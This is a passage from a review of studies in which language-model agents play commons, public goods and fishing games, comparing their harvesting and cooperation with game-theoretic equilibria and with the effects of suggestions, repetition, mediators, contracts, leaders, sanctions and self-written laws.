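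They were mainly interested in how a suggested harvest changes the answer, and tested suggestions of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30 tokens. When they suggested nothing, four of the models favoured 0 among these six values and three favoured 30. None favoured 11 or 18. (A model may have preferred a number outside the list, such as 10 or 20.)

Taking 0 is never a best reply in this game, because taking one token still earns something even if the other three players take their maximum of 90 in total. Taking 30 is a best reply if the others take 32 or fewer in total. A model that chose 30 could therefore have expected the others to hold back and taken advantage of it, but it might equally have simply picked the largest number allowed.

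The suggestions had a large effect. When the prompt presented 18, the equilibrium, as a pre-selected value that the model could change, the six models with usable data gave it a probability of 73% to 99%. These answers don't show that the models had found the equilibrium, because GPT-5.1 also gave a probability of 98% to 26, which has no basis in theory, when the prompt suggested it.

Small changes in wording could reverse the result. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18 a probability of 99% when that number was pre-selected, and 0% when the prompt added that the model could select any number it preferred. On average across all models and suggestions, the neutral wording raised the probability of the suggested number by 53 percentage points and the more permissive wording raised it by 42. Two other wordings, including one in which "the system suggests" the number, raised it by 70.

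People also follow suggestions in this game. In an earlier experiment, participants took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round without a suggestion, 12.9 when the suggestion was 11, and 19.8 when it was 23. The suggestion of 23 moved people 63% of the way from their no-suggestion average to 23, and moved models 59% of the way. The suggestion of 11 moved people 44% of the way, while models on average went slightly past 11.

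### When taking everything is the equilibrium

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with publicly available weights in six games. In their commons game, ten copies of a model share 100 tokens, and each can take up to 10. The tokens they leave triple, and all ten agents share the result equally. An agent that takes x tokens when the group takes X earns

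x + 0.3(100 − X).

An agent gains 1 and loses 0.3 for each extra token it takes, so taking 10 is best whatever the others do. Each agent earns 10 if everyone takes 10, and 30 if nobody takes anything. Unlike the token pool, this game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The agents play five rounds and know how many remain, so by backward induction self-interested agents take 10 in every round.

Some small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, took 9.5 to 10 tokens on average, close to the equilibrium. Several larger ones, including Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4, took 4.1 to 5.3. At that level, each agent earns about 19 to 22, twice as much as in equilibrium but well short of 30. Fewer than 1% of the results came close to the optimum.

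The small models' choices in the other games suggest that they weren't reasoning about the equilibrium. In one game, effort reduces an agent's own reward, and everyone's reward also depends on the lowest effort in the group. The small models chose nearly the maximum effort of 10, which happens to be best for the group. In another game, each agent needs to contribute about 1.25 tokens a round to avert a disaster, and the small models contributed 8.7 to 9.8. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models default to extreme choices and fail to tell the games apart.

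Across all six games, prompting agents to consider what others think moved their choices slightly towards the group's optimum. Prompting them to reason step by step had no clear effect.

### Agents that cooperate beyond the equilibrium

In Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played two market-like games. One is a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price for all. With two agents, an agent that produces x earns

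x(15 − X),

where X is the total. This is the token pool with two users and different numbers. In equilibrium each agent produces 5 and earns 25, and at the optimum each produces 3.75 and earns 28.1.

In one run, both agents started by producing 5. The first then cut back to 4 while the second stayed at 5. The second soon cut back too, and by round five both were producing 3.75. The researchers tested how the first agent would respond to cheating by setting its opponent's production to 5.625, the best reply to 3.75. The agent raised its own production to 5. When the researchers cut the opponent's production to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

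This resembles a forgiving trigger strategy, but the games had a known end after ten rounds, so theory predicts production of 5 in every round. The agents noticed the end only when it was close. In one run, an agent produced 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in round ten.

The instructions explain much of this cooperation. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. When told to maximise their total profit over all rounds, without further advice, the agents changed their choices very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

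The prompt that the researchers print for their other game, in which agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, gives agents much more guidance. It says that everyone gains if all lower their bids by the same factor. It also tells the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match an opponent who bids low and punish one who exploits it. Agents that follow this advice show that they can carry out a cooperative strategy, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

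Groups of more than two also learned to cooperate if agents could see how many others there were and what each did. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically. In theory the exact total is enough to sustain cooperation, but these agents didn't know the size of their group, so they couldn't work out a fair share. Telling them the group size while still hiding individual choices would show which piece of information they needed.

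### Why the results disagree

Groups in the energy experiment did worse than the equilibrium, while many in the commons and Cournot games did better, partly because the equilibria differ. With a discount factor of 0.95, self-interested users of the energy reserve conserve it, but self-interested players in the game with 100 tokens take everything they can. Agents that held back about half as much as they should would therefore show less restraint than the equilibrium in the energy experiment and more in the token game.

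The agents' instructions also differed. The energy agents were told to look after their own customers, with no suggestion of a joint plan. Yao and colleagues got both equilibrium play and cooperation from the same model by changing its instructions.

In the Cournot game, an agent that cuts back can see in the next round whether its opponent has done the same. In the energy reserve game, the benefit of cutting back comes a dozen or more rounds later, and agents never see who else is cutting back. Only the prospect of losing the reserve can restrain a selfish agent, so the agent has to look far ahead.

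No study has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Yao and colleagues also used a more capable Gemini model than the one in the energy experiment, where Gemini was the only model that did much better with more reasoning.

### Are models closer to equilibrium than people?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in games, mostly bargaining, cooperation and coordination games. According to his summary, models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. None of the studies uses a commons game, and some have no human participants of their own. Teo also took many of the results from abstracts, which rarely include the size of the differences.

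The summary also combines conflicting findings. In one study, by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. In equilibrium both players defect, so the model was further from equilibrium than people were.

Teo suggests that models solve well-known games by retrieving the textbook answer, which would bring them close to the equilibrium. The token pool is a good test of this idea because its design has been in the research literature since 1990. The seven models that Montero-Porras and colleagues tested didn't favour the equilibrium over the other five values unless the prompt suggested it. But they had to answer without reasoning first, and might do better if they could work through the payoffs.

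## Experiments that give language models rules, leaders or penalties

The agents in the last two sections mostly had to restrain themselves. A rule can instead change what an agent earns by taking more, so that restraint is the best response even for a selfish agent that will never meet the others again.

### The smallest fine that works

In the four-user token pool with a single harvest, the optimum is 11.5 tokens each and the equilibrium is 18.4. Suppose everyone takes 11.5. For a user who takes slightly more, the extra tokens earn 1.15 each, but they also lower the reward on the user's first 11.5 tokens by 0.2875 per extra token. The net gain is

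1.15 − 0.2875 = 0.8625 per extra token.

A whole extra token above 11.5 gains 0.84. A fine of 0.8625 for each token above 11.5 exceeds this gain, so 11.5 becomes a best reply. Larger excesses gain even less per token because the reward keeps falling, so the fine deters them too.

The fine also equals the damage each extra token does to the other users, since it lowers the reward on each of their 34.5 tokens by 0.025. A selfish user who faces the fine therefore makes the same comparison as a planner. With this fine, the only equilibrium is 11.5 tokens each, where nobody pays a fine. A smaller fine helps partly; at 0.4 per token, for example, the equilibrium is 15.2 tokens each. If inspectors notice only one violation in five, the fine has to be five times as large, or about 4.31 per token.

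A fine changes incentives, while other interventions change what agents know about each other or only the wording of their instructions. Information can change how even a selfish agent behaves, as the theory of hidden harvests showed. Wording alone shouldn't change a selfish agent's behavior unless it changes what the agent expects the others to do.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several mechanisms on the same models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played together three times.

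None of the four games has a stock that regrows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. In the public goods game, contributions grow by half and three players share the result. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers would both do well charging $5, but each gains by undercutting the other until both charge $2. In the trust game, one player invests money with another, who can share the proceeds or keep them.

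In a single round without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

- *Repetition.* The same players continue with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round if the other player retaliates. At a discount factor of 0.8, those losses are worth 4 today.
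- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both players use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone. Anyone who stays out then has nobody to exploit.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a lone defector has to pay the other player more than 1, cooperating is best whatever the other does. This works like the fine in the token pool, except that the money goes to the victim.

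The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and then voted on which one to use.

Repetition gives players a future to protect and information about past play. Reputation adds information about strangers, while contracts change the payoffs directly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, although reputation requires the fuller record. By the trigger-strategy calculation, the critical discount factor is at most 0.63 in any of the four games, so a continuation probability of 0.8 is enough to sustain cooperation. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The theory therefore shows that each mechanism can sustain cooperation but does not predict that one will work better than another.

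The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games follow from the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods, 3 players | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
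| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

This is direct evidence that repetition alone can sustain a good deal of cooperation among language models, since the players had no chat and no outside enforcer. But repetition worked much less well in the three-player game, which of the four games is the most like a commons.

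Strategic risk may be part of the reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trigger strategy is a better choice than always defecting if the other player is at least 25% likely to use it too. In the public goods game, it is better only if each of the other two players is at least 50% likely to use it. A larger group is also more likely to include a weak model that defects from the start.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation rose to 99% of the possible gain under repetition and to about 100% under mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. The simulation is a limited test of whether an owner could gain by deviating. Once the population had settled, an owner could gain little by switching to another of the six models, but a model or strategy outside the test might have done better.

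Raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to the effect of repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Theory gives no reason to expect a change, because both values are above the critical value of 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the critical discount factor affects the models' behavior. A test at 0.4, where cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, would show whether the models respond to incentives or cooperate whenever a game repeats.

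### Why records of past behaviour helped less

When agents could see a partner's reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. That would deter selfish players if cooperation were rewarded, but the agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

A record can also mislead, because a player who defected may have been punishing a cheat. Agents did worse with the fuller record, even though it should show when this happened, possibly because they found the longer history hard to use. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts.

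Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about reputation, judging by the title of their paper, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (MASs are multi-agent systems).

Mediators and contracts required less of the agents, because one good proposal was enough for everybody. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better in the mixed population. But both mechanisms need somebody to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments. Fishermen who land their catch at different harbours would first have to create and fund such an authority.

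### Leaders who cannot give orders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds leaders to a version of GovSim with eight agents and six rounds. The fish left in the lake multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. Before each harvest, candidates write policy agendas and the other agents vote. The winner's agenda appears in everyone's instructions, but each agent still chooses its own catch in private. Only the leader sees the true catches and reports on them to the group.

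The leader therefore changes information and wording but not payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such a leader cannot solve a single-round dilemma, because defecting remains the best choice. When the lake's stock regrows between rounds, restraint can be an equilibrium even without a leader, and the leader's agenda may help agents settle on it.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. With GPT-4o and instructions to be honest, 63% of the groups with elected leaders lasted all six rounds, but none of the leaderless groups did.

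The elected and leaderless groups differed in more than leadership. Four of the eight agents in each elected group were candidates with instructions about how much to value their own catch and the group's, while leaderless groups had no such agents. Some candidates restrained themselves whether or not they won.

Groups with a single appointed leader provide better evidence of a leader's influence. With a "prosocial" leader, 90% of GPT-4o groups lasted all six rounds. The leader's restraint alone could not have saved the lake, so the agenda must have influenced the other seven members. With a "competitive" leader, groups lasted 1.1 rounds on average, compared with 1.9 without a leader.

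The effect was even clearer with 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Leaderless groups always emptied the lake in the first round, while groups with one prosocial leader always survived. But the groups with a leader fished cautiously, catching about 1.4 units per agent each round, although a full lake could support 2.5 with average regrowth.

Elections helped mainly by keeping competitive agents from becoming leaders. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most often, and competitive ones frequently got no votes. But losing candidates could still fish, and nobody could make them follow the winner's agenda. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive agent took 11.5 units a round, more than twice as much as the prosocial one.

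### Penalties that agents may use

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a way to enforce cooperation in a public goods game. Seven agents play for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. They can join a group without sanctions or one where members can spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. Each group's contributions grow by 60% before its members share them equally.

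If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its giver, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens a round by contributing nothing. If the other six each spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, more than it gained. But the option to punish changes incentives only if agents expect each other to use it.

People in an earlier experiment with this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed 18.7 but almost never punished. All the models preferred rewarding to punishing, which saves tokens because a reward transfers one token between agents, while a punishment destroys four. But rewards encourage contributions only if they go to agents who contribute.

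OpenAI's early reasoning models did worse. The o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69% of their decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can lead models to selfish strategies that harm the group, but their data are less clear. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens (the last figure comes from a single run). In CoopEval, newer models defected in single-round games even without reasoning.

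The study has no condition in which nobody can use sanctions, so it can't show how much they helped. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games with and without punishment. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiment used as a benchmark, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 among model agents. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which would defeat its purpose. But the penalty rule differed between models and people, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Dante's *From Swords to Syntax* (2025) also studies model agents with and without sanctions, in a commons.

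The size of the penalty matters too. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed their assigned strategies and reliably punished those they were supposed to punish. Defectors still took over by the second iteration when the model set the size of the penalties, but agents switched to cooperation when the researchers set higher ones. This fits the token-pool calculation, since cheating remains profitable if the fine is too small.

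A fine also does not replace the fish that were taken. In the GovSim lake of Piatti and colleagues, if one agent takes the 60 tonnes that the others leave, the lake is empty no matter how large the fine is. If the group can return those 60 tonnes at once, they double and the lake is full again by the next month.

*Restitution Over Deterrence* tests a rule that lets a majority vote to return an agent's catch to the pool in a fishing game. Without it, a single greedy outsider wipes out the stock within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't prevent the collapse. The rule improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. An agent has less reason to overfish if it may have to give back its catch, and returning the catch protects the stock even from an agent that ignores incentives.

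### A fishery that writes its own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own laws as short computer programs, whereas in the experiments above the researchers decided which institutions were possible. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or remove a member. Software first tests each proposal and shows its immediate effects. If a majority then approves it, the law applies in every later round.

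Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. As in GovSim, the remaining fish double, but each agent also needs seven units a round to stay in the game. An agent that catches less has to use its savings and leaves permanently if they run out.

This makes the game different from GovSim, where agents can let a depleted lake recover by taking nothing for a month. Here, five agents without savings have to take a total of 35 units every round. If the stock drops to 60, taking 35 leaves 25, which grow to 50. The next harvest leaves 15, which grow to 30, too few for everyone. Agents deplete the lake whenever the stock is below 70, even if they take only what they need.

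Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in three environments. The table shows the percentage of the 40 runs in each condition that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run still counts if the group voted to remove a member.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable harvest at that capacity | Five agents' needs | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
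|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement when fish were plentiful is promising but uncertain, because its p-value rises from .035 to .211 after a correction for six comparisons. Rehm's measure of excessive harvesting hardly changed (20.8% without laws and 19.8% with them), so it isn't clear that the laws worked by restraining catches. When fish were scarce, the laws did not significantly improve survival.

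Under the most severe scarcity, the lake could still feed four agents (4 × 7 = 28), so removing one member while the lake was full would have been enough. Agents often proposed removals, but most of the bills that named specific members would have removed two or more at once. One of 91 such bills passed.

Two changes, extended reasoning and a shared reserve of 100 units, raised survival in this environment from 2.5% to 27.5%. With extended reasoning, groups proposed and approved more removals. The reserve was enough to cover the final shortage of seven units a round for 14 rounds. Agents still had to pass a law to distribute it, but ten of the 40 groups with the reserve kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws on its own raised survival to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

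Rehm also varied how voters saw a single removal law. In the votes, 8.3% were in favour when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim. A selfish voter has some reason to prefer the delay, because a later removal may never happen or may fall on somebody else. But approval was still 32.6% when voters were told who the future victim would be.

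In another test under severe scarcity, agents voted on a law that would remove them. The law and the lake stayed the same, and only the instructions varied. With no added sentence, 34% of votes were in favour. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.
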